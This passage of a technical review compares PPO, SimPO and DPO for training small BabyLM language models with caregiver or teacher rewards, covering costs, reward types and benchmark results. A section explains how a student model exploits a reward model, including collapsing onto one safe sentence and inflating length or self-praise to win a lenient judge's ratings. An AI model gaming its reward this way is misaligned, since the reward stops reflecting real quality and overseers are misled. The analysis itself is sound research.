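| +0.1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.12, clipped | no further push |
| −0.1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | −0.08, clipped | no further push |
| −0.1 | 0.13 | 1.3 | −0.13 | PPO lowers the probability |

In the last case, updates for other tokens have raised the probability of a token with a negative advantage. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient from becoming zero, so PPO can lower that probability again.

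The value network trains at the same time, minimizing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The student then samples a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

Clipping limits the change per batch but not the change over a whole run. A token whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten batches ends up about six times as probable. Only the KL penalty pulls the student back towards its starting point.

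### Memory and running time

SimPO holds only the student in memory during an update, while PPO typically uses up to four networks. The estimates below are for a student with 124 million parameters, the size of the BabyLM baseline, and a reward model with about 70 million. They assume 32-bit numbers and the Adam optimiser, which means 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 4 for each frozen one.

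| Network | SimPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Student, trained | 2.0 GB | 2.0 GB |
| Value network, trained | – | 2.0 GB, or almost nothing as an extra layer on the student |
| Reference model, frozen | – | 0.5 GB |
| Reward model, frozen | – | 0.3 GB |
| **Total before activations** | **2.0 GB** | **2.8 to 4.8 GB** |

At this size the difference hardly matters, because one ordinary graphics card can hold everything. If all four networks had 8 billion parameters, SimPO would need 128 GB of memory and PPO 320 GB.

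Sampling is the bigger burden for a small student. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer model with roughly 9 million parameters, far smaller than its reward model, and each PPO run still took about six hours on an H100 processor. A run lasted up to 6,000 steps of 1,024 utterances, or about 6 million utterances, which comes to 37 million words at six words per utterance. The 2025 rules would have allowed a BabyLM student to generate this much, but it is nearly four times the 2026 limit for Strict-Small.

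### Three kinds of reward

PPO works with a score from any source, and papers often describe the results in the same words regardless of the source. What we can conclude from a result depends on where the score came from, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of source.

A learned reward model is a network trained on labelled outcomes, such as human preferences or caregivers' reactions. Only experiments with such a model test reward-model reinforcement learning as a whole, including the cost of the labels and the harm caused by the reward model's errors.

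A judged reward comes from a general language model prompted to provide it, like the story ratings that Mayer Martins and colleagues obtained from Llama. Experiments with judged rewards can show whether a language model's ratings are good enough to train a student. They provide no evidence about how many human labels a reward model needs, because they don't involve fitting one. The results also depend on the prompt and the judge.

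A fixed measure is a formula, such as the share of words that a response has in common with a reference answer. It gives the cleanest test of PPO because, unlike a learned reward model, it has no fitting errors. If word overlap rises, the algorithm works, though more overlap may not mean better language.

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, tried four rewards with PPO, none of which came from a learned reward model. One was a score from 0 to 5 given by the language model OLMo 2. They chose OLMo partly because other models they tried did not follow the output format, and they prompted it to give very short answers low scores.

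The other three rewards were closer to fixed measures: word overlap with a reply by Llama, similarity in meaning to that reply, and how the probability Llama gave the student's reply compared with the probabilities it gave ten of its own. The last two need a trained network, but not one fitted to preferences. These experiments therefore cannot show how PPO would have done with a reward model based on caregivers' reactions.

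Some rewards fall between the categories, such as one in the study by Liu and colleagues. It starts as a formula that compares a child's utterance with the caregiver's reply. A student that generates isolated utterances gets no reply, so the researchers fitted a network to predict the formula's value from the utterance alone. The result is a learned reward model whose labels come from a fixed formula.

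### The announced BabyLM baseline

Charpentier and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-xsmall, a small pretrained network for classifying text, as the reward model for their planned PPO baseline. It predicts whether a caregiver would react to an utterance with a "communicative response", the term used in the call for papers. The label is 0 if such a response follows and 1 if not.

Taken literally, this would punish the student for utterances that a caregiver answers with "okay". In *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, an earlier corpus study from the same line of research, timely responses count as positive feedback and clarification requests such as "what?" as negative. The call's abbreviation for its term, CR, also fits "clarification request", which is almost certainly what the organisers meant.

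Clarification requests carry some information about grammar. In the transcripts examined in *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, caregivers ask for clarification more often after ungrammatical utterances and acknowledge grammatical ones more often. But the signal is noisy, because a caregiver may also say "what?" when the child mumbled or the television was on, and all these cases get the same label.

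The student samples its utterances from its unmodified probabilities. After PPO training, the organisers keep the checkpoint with the highest mean reward.

A length rule overrides the classifier. An utterance gets −1 if it has fewer than 3 tokens or does not reach an end marker within 20 tokens. Charpentier and colleagues call this rejection sampling, a term that normally means discarding samples, but here the bad samples stay in the batch and lower the probability of similar ones. Without the rule, the student could presumably do well by answering "yes" to everything, since "yes" rarely needs clarification. With it, the student also learns to avoid "yes" where a child would naturally say it.

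The call doesn't specify whether PPO receives the classifier's probability or a strict 0 or 1, and the choice affects training. With probabilities, an utterance that scores 0.97 earns a higher reward than one that scores 0.93, so the student can keep optimizing for differences that may be only noise in the classifier. With a strict 0 or 1, both utterances would get the same reward.

### What caregiver rewards changed

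This baseline has no published score, but researchers have tested very similar rewards on smaller student models. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (Nikolaus and Fourtassi, 2025) compared models trained only on speech to children with the same models after further training with reinforcement learning. The reward model predicted clarification requests. The fine-tuned models produced more grammatical utterances, but their scores on grammar benchmarks did not improve.

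The benchmarks may test for the wrong errors. In the seminar talk *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, Fourtassi (2026) pointed out that at least 40% of the errors in children's ungrammatical utterances are omissions of a required element, as in "need some milk". BLiMP and Zorro, a similar test with a vocabulary suited to children, do not target this kind of error. A student could therefore stop dropping subjects without scoring higher on either test.

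Liu and colleagues extended this work to four kinds of feedback. Liu was also one of the BabyLM organisers, and the study uses the same DeBERTa network and length rule as the announced baseline. The researchers pretrained small GPT-2-style models on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of caregivers' speech. For each kind of feedback, they labelled the caregivers' replies automatically and fitted reward models to predict the label from the child's utterance:

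- Communicative feedback covers clarification requests and acknowledgements such as "okay", with a separate reward model for each.
- Structural alignment measures how far the caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure.
- Semantic contingency measures how close the reply is in meaning to the child's utterance.
- Affective feedback measures warmth and approval in the reply.

For structural alignment, a program labels each word with its part of speech and lists the pairs of neighbouring labels. The score is the number of pairs that both speakers used, divided by the length of the longer list. If a child says "I want juice" and the caregiver answers "you want milk now", they share pronoun–verb and verb–noun, and the caregiver adds noun–adverb, so they score 2/3. The measure is rather strict. The paper's example of alignment, "I eat" and "Mommy eats too", would probably score 0, because "I"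 is a pronoun and "Mommy" is a noun.

After PPO, the researchers sampled up to 10,000 utterances per run and used a classifier trained on children's conversations to label each one as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the share of grammatical utterances compared with the same models before PPO, adjusted for utterance length and the rate of non-words.

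| Reward | 1M words of pretraining | 10M words of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Clarification requests | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgements | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

A second measure, based on a grammar-correction model, gave largely the same results. The researchers left the models pretrained on 100,000 words out of these estimates because they produced so many non-words and varied so much between runs. The researchers used three pretraining seeds and three fine-tuning seeds at each size, so the overall pattern is fairly trustworthy, though only for this one small architecture.

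None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. Both scores rose when the researchers trained with a reward model fitted to the labelled sentences of those two benchmarks. That reward model had seen the kind of sentences in the tests, so the gain is weak evidence about ordinary learning. But it shows that PPO can raise these scores when the reward carries the right information, so the weak point is more likely the caregiver rewards than PPO.

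The gain in grammatical utterances may also come partly from the student using simpler sentences, which lets it make fewer mistakes without learning more grammar. After training on structural alignment, the student produced sentences such as "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey", while before PPO it produced "have you not any other little boys?" The adjustment for length removes some of this effect, but it doesn't account for some five-word sentences being harder than others.

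Liu and colleagues suggest that semantic contingency lowered grammaticality because caregivers often repeat a child's faulty sentence in corrected form. The reply is very close in meaning to the error, so the error earns a high reward. They also found that this reward increased the students' use of content words and that affective feedback led to longer utterances.

### How a student exploits a reward model

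For semantic contingency, the reward model may have predicted its labels well, but the labels were a poor guide to grammar. Exploitation is a different problem, in which the student finds utterances that the reward model scores higher than the people or formula behind the labels would.

Selection alone can cause this, without any intent. Suppose 100 utterances are equally good and the reward model's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest-scoring utterance is overrated by about 0.25. PPO makes high-scoring utterances more likely, so it favours overrated ones, and the error grows as the student's utterances become less like the text used to train the reward model. With caregiver rewards, the student's utterances differ from that text from the start. Liu and colleagues trained their reward models on children's utterances, but their students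 had first learned language from caregivers' utterances.

The typical sign of reward exploitation is a mean reward that keeps rising while an independent measure stalls or falls, as in Çağatan and Akgün's runs with an entropy bonus. The samples often become more alike as well. To tell exploitation from a badly chosen target, one can label a few hundred of the student's new utterances by hand for the quality that the reward model predicts. If the reward model's scores are higher than the labels justify, the student is exploiting it. If the scores match the labels and the grammar still gets worse, the target is wrong.

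The KL penalty limits how much the student gains from an error in the reward model. At the optimum of the penalised objective, an overrating of 0.25 multiplies an utterance's probability by $e^{0.25/\beta}$. This factor is 3.5 when $\beta=0.2$ and 148 when $\beta=0.05$.

Liu and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training with an adaptive controller, which raises $\beta$ when the measured divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. The student can therefore drift up to the target even if a smaller change would have been enough. Their target was 6. If this is the total for an utterance, as is usual, then at the target each token of a six-token utterance is on average 2.7 times as probable under the student as under the reference model.

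The divergence target still leaves a lot of room for the student to collapse onto a single sentence. Suppose the student generates each utterance without any opening words, and its reference model generates "i don't know" 1% of the time. If PPO trained the student to produce only that sentence, the divergence would be $\log 100\approx4.6$, still below the target. The sentence also passes the length rule and would hardly ever prompt a clarification request. Liu and colleagues made such a collapse less likely by starting each utterance with one or two words from real caregiver speech. They also added small terms for entropy and next-word prediction to the loss.

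For a strict 0/1 reward, we can calculate how much divergence the task requires. If 90% of the student's utterances already score 1, the student can reach a perfect mean reward by dropping the other 10% and keeping the rest in their old proportions, which gives a divergence of $-\log 0.9\approx0.11$. A student that has reached a divergence of 3 has changed far more than a perfect reward requires.

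Length rules only stop the student from exploiting the reward model with empty or endless utterances. Between 3 and 20 tokens, the student can still adopt whatever length the reward model scores highest. The log should therefore include utterance length and a measure of variety, such as the share of distinct utterances in a batch, alongside the reward and the KL divergence.

In both the announced baseline and Liu and colleagues' work, the final checkpoint is the one with the highest mean reward. If the student has begun to exploit the reward model, this tends to be the checkpoint where it exploits the reward model most. It is safer to choose the checkpoint that scores best on a measure PPO never optimised, such as a separate grammaticality classifier, and to keep BLiMP for the final test.

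When people provide the labels, researchers can also have them rate the student's latest responses, then refit the reward model with those ratings. This isn't possible with transcripts of past conversations, because they contain no caregiver replies to the student's new responses. A teacher model could play the caregiver, but the new labels would then be judged rewards.

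## Comparisons on small models trained with a teacher

The PPO baseline that the BabyLM organisers announced has no published score, so the closest evidence at this scale comes from two entries to the 2025 Interaction track. Mayer Martins and colleagues trained a student with PPO and reported its scores alongside those of the SimPO baseline. Padovani and colleagues trained the same dialogue model with DPO and PPO in separate runs. Neither team fitted a reward model to preferences, so their results apply to PPO with rewards that come from a judge or a fixed measure.

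### PPO on story ratings

Mayer Martins and colleagues first pretrained a GPT-2 Small student on 90% of the BabyLM corpus for ten epochs, a word exposure of 900 million. This left the remaining tenth of the allowance for outside text free for the teacher. In the PPO stage, the student wrote 331,200 stories in batches of 360, with at most 90 new tokens per story. Every story continued the same 16-word opening, which promises a long, magical tale about a faraway land. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated each one from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and the student received the reward

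$$R=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{3}s_i+\alpha\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}\right]+r_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the three ratings, $L$ is the length of the story, $L_{\max}$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The last term, the KL penalty, is negative. Dividing by $1+\alpha$ keeps the rest of the reward between 0 and 1.

The highest-rated story from this student got 2 for readability, 3 for coherence and 3 for creativity, with a length of 76. The ratings contribute $8/9=0.889$ and the length contributes $0.4\times0.76=0.304$. Their sum divided by 1.4 is 0.85, the reward printed in the paper, so the printed rewards leave out the KL term.

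The length bonus is large compared with the ratings these students usually got. One extra rating point adds 0.079 to the reward, the same as 28 extra words would. A 90-word story that Llama rates 0, 0, 0 gets $0.36/1.4=0.26$ before the KL penalty. One 63-word sample story rated 1, 0, 0 got the same 0.26.

The paper defines $L$ in words and $L_{\max}$ in tokens, and the lengths it prints match the word counts of the stories. The 90-word story is therefore a limiting case, because a student limited to 90 tokens can write 90 words only if every word is a single token. Rare and invented words split into several tokens, so the student can get a slightly higher reward by choosing common words. That might also make the stories a little easier to read.

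The researchers started PPO from six checkpoints of the same pretraining run, taken after 20, 50, 90, 200, 500 and 900 million words. The student from the 20-million-word checkpoint learned to write longer stories, but its ratings stayed close to zero. We would expect this from the formula. If almost every story is rated 0, 0, 0, the student can't learn from the ratings which stories are better, but lengthening a story from 25 to 90 words still raises the reward from 0.07 to 0.26.

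Students from the 90- and 200-million-word checkpoints gained the most in ratings. The student from the 900-million-word checkpoint gained less but ended with the highest ratings and the shortest stories, so it seems to have relied least on the length bonus. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that a student needs between 20 and 50 million words of pretraining before it can learn from this kind of feedback.

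Llama was a rather lenient judge. Its instructions include "Be nice!" and reserve a coherence rating of 2 for stories that are not cut off. The story rated 2, 3, 3 stops mid-sentence but still got 3 for coherence. It also repeatedly calls itself a story, once "a great story", and the researchers note that this appeals directly to the evaluation. The student wrote it early, in the 25th of 920 batches, so it was probably a lucky sample rather than a trick learned through PPO. The entropy of the students' writing also hardly changed during PPO, which is evidence against a collapse onto one successful story.

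### What PPO added to the test scores

The table compares the student before and after PPO with two of the organisers' baselines, all as reported by Mayer Martins and colleagues.

| Test | SimPO baseline | GPT-2 baseline | Student before PPO | Student after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 72.16 | 74.88 | 77.52 | 77.53 |
| BLiMP Supplement | 61.22 | 63.32 | 56.62 | 56.72 |
| EWoK | 51.92 | 51.67 | 51.36 | 51.41 |
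| COMPS | 55.05 | 56.17 | 55.20 | 55.18 |
| Entity tracking | 28.06 | 31.51 | 30.34 | 33.11 |
| GLUE | 50.35 | 52.18 | 53.14 | 52.46 |

EWoK tests knowledge of the physical and social world, and COMPS tests whether a model applies the properties of a general concept to a more specific one. GLUE here means seven tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections. The model gets extra supervised training on each of these tasks before the test. In entity tracking, a text describes objects moving in and out of numbered boxes. The model should give the true contents of a box a higher probability than four false descriptions, so guessing scores 20%.

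The student led the SimPO baseline on BLiMP by 5.36 points before PPO and 5.37 points after, so PPO contributed practically nothing to this lead. On GLUE, PPO reduced the lead from 2.79 points to 2.11. PPO widened the lead substantially only in entity tracking, from 2.28 points to 5.05.

The size of the KL divergence may explain why so little changed. It rose early in training, and the adaptive controller then held it at about 6. If that is the total for a story, as is usual, each token in a 90-token story became on average only about 7% more probable than under the reference model. A fixed divergence target is much stricter for long responses than for short ones. The caregiver-reward experiments of Liu and colleagues had the same target, but it allows each token in a six-token utterance to become on average 2.7 times as probable.

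The lead before PPO can't be attributed to using next-word prediction instead of SimPO either, because the two students differ in too many other ways. Mayer Martins and colleagues pretrained with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, ten times that of the organisers' baselines, and with a different batch size and random seed. Their student trained on human text throughout, while Llama generated up to half of the SimPO student's training text. Their student also made ten passes through its corpus, while the SimPO student went through its corpus in 20 separate rounds.

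We can estimate how much the training settings matter by comparing the GPT-2 baseline with the student before PPO. Both are GPT-2 Small models trained for ten epochs of next-word prediction, one on the full BabyLM corpus and the other on 90% of it. The student scores 2.6 points higher on BLiMP and 6.7 points lower on BLiMP Supplement. Differences of this size can therefore arise without a teacher, and most of the gaps between the SimPO baseline and the PPO student are no larger.

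The SimPO and GPT-2 baselines make a closer comparison, since Charpentier and colleagues trained both with the same architecture and learning rate. The SimPO baseline scores 2.7 points lower than GPT-2 on BLiMP, 2.1 lower on the Supplement and 3.5 lower on entity tracking. These differences reflect the whole recipe, including its rounds and its Llama text, and could be due to the replaced half of the corpus as much as to the SimPO loss.

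### The official averages

The organisers ranked entries by two averages, one for language tasks and one for human-likeness. The macro average is the mean of the two. They published no averages for the student before PPO, but these can be calculated from its scores. The language-task average gives equal weight to the six scores in the table. The official human-likeness average appears to be the mean of two scores from tests with made-up words, one for the order in which a model learns words, and one that combines two measures of human reading.

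| Model | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| SimPO baseline | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| Student before PPO (calculated) | 20.6 | 54.0 | 37.3 |
| Student after PPO | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |

Before PPO, the student would have tied with the SimPO baseline at 37.3, so its final lead of 0.3 points is about as large as its gain during PPO. That gain depends heavily on entity tracking, which rose 2.77 points. This alone adds 0.46 to the average for language tasks, but the average rose only 0.37 because GLUE fell.

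Even so, the PPO entry was the only one in the official Interaction results to beat the SimPO baseline on the macro average. The runner-up, CLASS-IT, which fine-tunes a small model on instructions, scored 36.6. The SimPO baseline was hard to beat despite its lower grammar scores because it did well on human-likeness. It scored 3.3 points above plain GPT-2 there, though 1.3 points below it on language tasks.

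Models with similar averages can also have different strengths. In one of the tests with made-up words, the model turns an adjective into a noun ending in "-ity" or "-ness", and the score is the correlation between its choices and people's. The PPO student scored 0.711, compared with 0.510 for SimPO, but it had already reached 0.701 before PPO. The PPO student's predictions were almost unrelated to human reading, at 0.002 for eye tracking and 0.000 for self-paced reading. SimPO scored higher, though still low, at 0.091 and 0.035.

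### Is the gain in entity tracking real?

Mayer Martins and colleagues think that entity tracking improved because writing a coherent story requires keeping track of its characters and objects. This is plausible, but they trained each student with only one random seed, and scores on the test are known to be unstable. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats entity tracking as a supplementary measure because it appears noisier than BLiMP and COMPS. In Padovani and colleagues' pretraining run, the score fluctuated between 20% and 40% and never settled.

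The choice of pretraining text can shift the score by far more than 3 points. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared small models trained on a BabyLM corpus with models trained on Britannica text for the same number of steps. The BabyLM models scored 5.5 to 7.5 points higher on BLiMP. On entity tracking, they scored 5.6, 11.1 and 20.7 points lower in three of the four comparisons and 1.3 points higher in the fourth. The 2.77-point gain comes from one run, so attributing it to story feedback would require repeating the PPO stage with several seeds and seeing the gain each time.

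Padovani and colleagues' results also make the storytelling explanation less likely. Three of their four PPO runs raised entity tracking by 3.4 to 5.4 points, even though the student in those runs was learning to give short replies to a caregiver, which hardly requires following objects through a text. The fourth run lowered the score by more than 14 points.

The gain could also come from how the test is built. Some of the false descriptions add objects to the true contents of a box or remove them, so the five candidates can differ in length. A student that has become more or less likely to end a sentence early could rank the candidates differently without tracking the objects any better. A PPO run rewarded only for length, which would need no teacher, would show whether this explains the gain.

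### How much data and computing the feedback needed

Mayer Martins and colleagues emphasise the improvement in storytelling. After PPO, the student from the 90-million-word checkpoint had an average total rating of 2.3, higher than the 500-million-word checkpoint had without PPO. They conclude that 1 million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of pretraining. Charpentier and colleagues' summary of the paper instead gives the equivalent as a model trained on 100 million tokens.

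A rating of 2.3 out of 9 means both students still wrote poor stories. The conversion from ratings to words of pretraining also depends on how quickly ratings rise with ordinary pretraining. Where they barely rise, even a small gain in rating corresponds to hundreds of millions of words.

PPO was also trained to raise Llama's ratings, while next-word prediction was not, and only about a quarter of the corpus consists of stories. A fairer comparison would train a student on 1 million words of good stories, for instance by Llama, and then rate it on the same opening. If it did as well, the benefit would come from practising the right kind of text and not from reinforcement learning. Ratings by people, or by a model that took no part in the training, would show how far the improvement extends beyond Llama's own ratings. Mayer Martins and colleagues say that human annotations would strengthen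 the result.

The 1 million "words of input" are almost certainly the ratings, since three ratings for each of 331,200 stories make 993,600 numbers. Counting the 16-word opening each time the student read it would give 5.3 million words, and the student's own writing, at about 60 words per story, would add another 20 million.

| Resource | PPO stage | Pretraining it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Words of input, by the paper's count | 1M | 410M |
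| Words written by the student | 20M | 0 |
| Time on A100 processors | 20 hours | about 3.6 hours |

The last figure is an estimate. Pretraining on 900 million words took 2 hours on four GPUs, or 8 GPU-hours, so 410 million words would take a little under half as long. By this estimate, the PPO stage used 5 to 6 times as much compute as the pretraining it matched. PPO is worthwhile here only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, as in BabyLM, where the rules limit the number of words but not the amount of compute.

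The PPO student received far less feedback from its teacher than the SimPO student, but this doesn't show that ratings are more effective per word than corrections. The two students had nearly the same official averages before the PPO student received any ratings, and their pretraining differed.

The paper gives no story ratings for the SimPO baseline, so storytelling cannot be compared. These ratings would be easy to collect, because the organisers have published the model and the paper includes the opening and rating instructions. Llama's ratings might be biased, though, because it generated much of the text used to train the SimPO student.

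Under the 2026 rules, the PPO stage would fit the Strict track but not Strict-Small, where a student may write at most 10 million words for its teacher to read. At 60 words per story, this allows about 167,000 stories, half as many as in 2025. That might be enough, since ratings rose fastest over the first 100,000 stories. The amount of pretraining text is a greater concern. A Strict-Small student can reach 100 million words of exposure only by reading the same 10 million words ten times, but the threshold of 20 to 50 million words comes from students that had read each text once. It is unclear whether a student can also reach the threshold by rereading text.

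### DPO and PPO on the same dialogue model

Padovani and colleagues come closer to a comparison of methods, because all their runs start from one pretrained model, llamalogue. It has 135 million parameters and uses the architecture of Meta's Llama. They pretrained it for ten epochs on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. Each training text is three consecutive turns with speaker labels. They then trained the model further to make the child's side of the conversation more fitting.

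For DPO, the researchers built each preference pair from a caregiver's utterance in unused transcripts. The child's real reply was the chosen response, and a random child utterance was the rejected one. After "what is it?", for example, the real reply was "a baby caterpillar!" and the random one was "I'm just pretending." They matched the two replies in length and removed pairs in which the child's reply repeated the caregiver's words, so that the model could not pick the right answer by length or copied words. About 26,000 pairs remained, and they used 18,000 for training and 8,000 for testing.

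A second DPO run used synthetic pairs. Llama-3.2-3B, playing a young child, wrote the chosen replies. The rejected replies were still random utterances from the transcripts, but the researchers could not match their lengths to those of the chosen replies. Llama's replies varied in quality. To "can you say that?" it answered "yes, mother can say that." To "the bottom ones come off" it repeated the sentence, against its instructions.

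The PPO runs used the four rewards described earlier, three based on Llama's replies or probabilities and one on ratings by OLMo 2. The main test was whether the model gave the child's real reply a higher probability than the random one.

| Training after pretraining | Dialogue pairs | BLiMP | Zorro | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 56.05 | 65.5 | 30.66 |
| DPO, natural pairs | 68.4 | 55.64 | 64.8 | 32.66 |
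| DPO, synthetic pairs | 64.9 | 55.51 | 62.7 | 31.29 |
| PPO, word overlap | 62.0 | 55.14 | 62.5 | 16.20 |
| PPO, similarity in meaning | 61.1 | 56.36 | 64.7 | 34.64 |
| PPO, OLMo's rating | 60.6 | 55.31 | 65.2 | 36.03 |
| PPO, Llama's probability | 63.7 | 55.10 | 63.7 | 34.05 |

With natural pairs, DPO raised accuracy on the dialogue pairs by 4.1 points, while all four PPO runs lowered it by 0.6 to 3.7 points. With 8,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 64% has a standard error of about half a point. The gain with natural pairs is clearly larger than that, but the 0.6-point gain with synthetic pairs is not. None of the methods improved the Zorro score, and BLiMP scores all changed by less than one point.

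The natural training pairs come from the same procedure as the test pairs, so DPO trained on exactly the distinction that the test measures, between a real reply and a random one. No PPO run trained on that contrast, so this result does not show that DPO is better than PPO.

The synthetic run kept the same loss and caregivers' utterances but used chosen replies written by Llama, and most of the gain disappeared. This run is the closest match for the PPO runs, since three of the PPO rewards also depend on Llama. DPO's advantage over the PPO runs with those three rewards is 1.2 to 3.8 points with synthetic pairs and 4.7 to 7.3 points with natural pairs.

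During training on synthetic pairs, the gap between the implicit rewards of chosen and random replies grew faster than with natural pairs, even though the model learned less about real conversation. The model may have learned to recognise Llama's style, the risk described earlier for recipes in which a teacher writes every chosen response. It could also have used reply length, since the researchers did not match the lengths of chosen and random replies. The experiment used DPO, but SimPO would learn from the same pairs, and only its division by length would offer some protection.

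### Why PPO did badly on dialogue

One problem was that the word-overlap and similarity rewards compare the student's answer with a single reply by Llama, although a caregiver's question usually has many good answers. To "what is it?" Llama answered "a big tree." A student that gave the child's real answer, "a baby caterpillar", would have matched only one of Llama's three words, "a". The researchers tried averaging the reward over ten Llama replies but found the result too noisy.

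The reward based on Llama's probability has a different weakness. It favors short, common replies because it uses the log-probability of the whole reply without dividing by length. The student already beat about six of Llama's ten replies before PPO and eight at its best, while its accuracy on the dialogue pairs fell slightly.

PPO training was also unstable. Some runs crashed or suddenly lost reward, so Padovani and colleagues planned to test every PPO model after one pass over its prompts. With OLMo's ratings, the reward rose by only half a point on a scale from 0 to 5 and began to fall after about 3,000 steps, so they used the checkpoint at step 5,000 instead. They did not search extensively for good settings, and they describe the project as a pilot study. With better tuning, PPO might not have harmed the models and DPO might have improved them more.

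That same checkpoint had the highest entity-tracking score in the study, 36.03, and the lowest accuracy on the dialogue pairs. The entity-tracking score varied so much during pretraining that this result is weak evidence that the model learned anything about following objects from OLMo's ratings. The model trained with the word-overlap reward scored 16.20, below the 20% expected from guessing. This training seems to have led it to prefer certain false descriptions, which is one more reason to think that a model's wording habits affect its score on this test.

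DPO used far fewer tokens than PPO, mainly because it used fewer examples. Its dataset had 245,480 tokens, compared with 3.0 million for three of the PPO runs and 9.9 million for the run with Llama's probability. The DPO data contain about 14 tokens per pair, and the PPO total of 3.0 million comes to about 14 tokens for each of 220,000 caregiver utterances. That total is 12 times larger than DPO's because PPO used 12 times as many utterances. The run with Llama's probability needed more tokens because it used ten Llama replies per utterance.

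The counts also don't reflect repetition in the same way. DPO training went through its data ten times, for a total of about 2.5 million tokens. The PPO totals cover one pass over the prompts and Llama's replies and exclude everything the student wrote. The model trained on OLMo's ratings stopped a little over a third of the way through that pass. DPO and PPO were therefore much closer in the amount of text used in training than their dataset sizes suggest. DPO did need far fewer distinct conversations, which matters when transcripts are scarce.

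Padovani and colleagues also ran the SimPO baseline on their tests. It scored 77.7 on Zorro, well above all their own models, but only 58.1 on the dialogue pairs, below all of them. Neither score is strong evidence about SimPO, because the baseline had ten times as much training text, which probably explains its better grammar, and llamalogue had trained entirely on conversations in the format of the dialogue test.

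### Two GLUE scores for one baseline

The GLUE scores in the two papers can't be combined. Mayer Martins and colleagues report 50.35 for the SimPO baseline and Padovani and colleagues report 67.91, although both link to the same published model. Their scores for it are identical on BLiMP, BLiMP Supplement, EWoK and entity tracking, but differ on the test with made-up adjectives, where Mayer Martins and colleagues report 0.510 and Padovani and colleagues report the equivalent of 0.385. The SimPO baseline's official average for human-likeness fits 0.510 much better.

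Neither paper explains the difference on GLUE, but part of it may come from the choice of measure. The figure of 67.91 is the mean of seven task scores. Mayer Martins and colleagues describe all seven as accuracies, but two are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. Those two scores would each have to fall by about 61 points to explain the whole gap, so the extra training before the test is a more likely cause. Its settings can change the results a lot for such small models.

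SimPO's official average of 54.1 for language tasks implies a third GLUE score, about 56, if the other five scores are right. The PPO student's scores in the paper average exactly the official 54.4. On the official figures, SimPO would therefore lead the PPO student on GLUE by 56 to 52.5, whereas in Mayer Martins and colleagues' table it is 2 points behind.

GLUE scores are also of little use for judging llamalogue. On three of the seven tasks, the pretrained model and all six versions trained with DPO or PPO had identical scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, all seven models scored 64.04, most likely because each gave the more common answer every time. The model probably had no ability on these three tasks to begin with, so the similar averages, which lie between 51.1 and 52.1, do not show that feedback training preserved its abilities.

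### Changing only the objective

Neither paper compares SimPO and PPO on the same student with the same feedback, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has done so in 2026. The storytelling set-up could support this comparison with only modest changes. Because every story has the same opening, any two stories with different ratings form a preference pair. Two copies of the student could start from the same pretrained checkpoint, one training with PPO on the rewards and the other with SimPO on pairs ranked by those rewards.

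The SimPO copy should write new stories at regular intervals, since otherwise the experiment would also compare fresh data with old data. Both copies should write the same number of words. The length bonus must count in both rewards or in neither, because SimPO's division by length would not remove a preference for long stories from the labels. The average ratings are so low that many stories would tie, and without the bonus SimPO could learn nothing from a tied pair. PPO could still use both stories, so the experiment would measure this difference in data use.

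The new rules make such a comparison easier to enter in the challenge, since Choshen and colleagues allow both ratings and corrections in the text tracks. But its averages could not be compared with those from 2025, because the official tests have changed. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), they now include the English part of Global PIQA, a test of practical common sense, and no longer include the two tests with made-up words. One of those, the adjective test, supplied almost 18 of the PPO student's 20.8 points for human-likeness in 2025, and about 13 of SimPO's 20.4. On the remaining measures, SimPO is ahead in predicting human reading and only slightly behind in the order of word learning, at 0.074 against 0.080. The 2025 winner might well lose to the SimPO baseline on human-likeness under the 2026 tests.

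## Comparisons on large models with single-turn preferences

Several teams have compared preference objectives with reward-model reinforcement learning more directly on larger models, giving both the same starting model and the same labelled pairs. These studies used DPO rather than SimPO as the preference loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO and SimPO score about equally after tuning, so the results are a reasonable guide to SimPO, but they don't replace a test of it.

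### Dialogue and safety with Llama 2

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a public set of about 170,000 human comparisons between an assistant's replies. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model fitted to them. The researchers scored the results with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project that was not used in training. The mean score was 0.532 before preference training, 0.611 after DPO and 0.718 after PPO.

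GPT-4 also compared the two models' replies to 100 prompts. It preferred PPO's reply 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Human judges also preferred PPO's replies, by 45 to 29. These samples are small. With 72 decided comparisons, two equally good models would produce a lead at least as large as 42 to 30 about one time in five.

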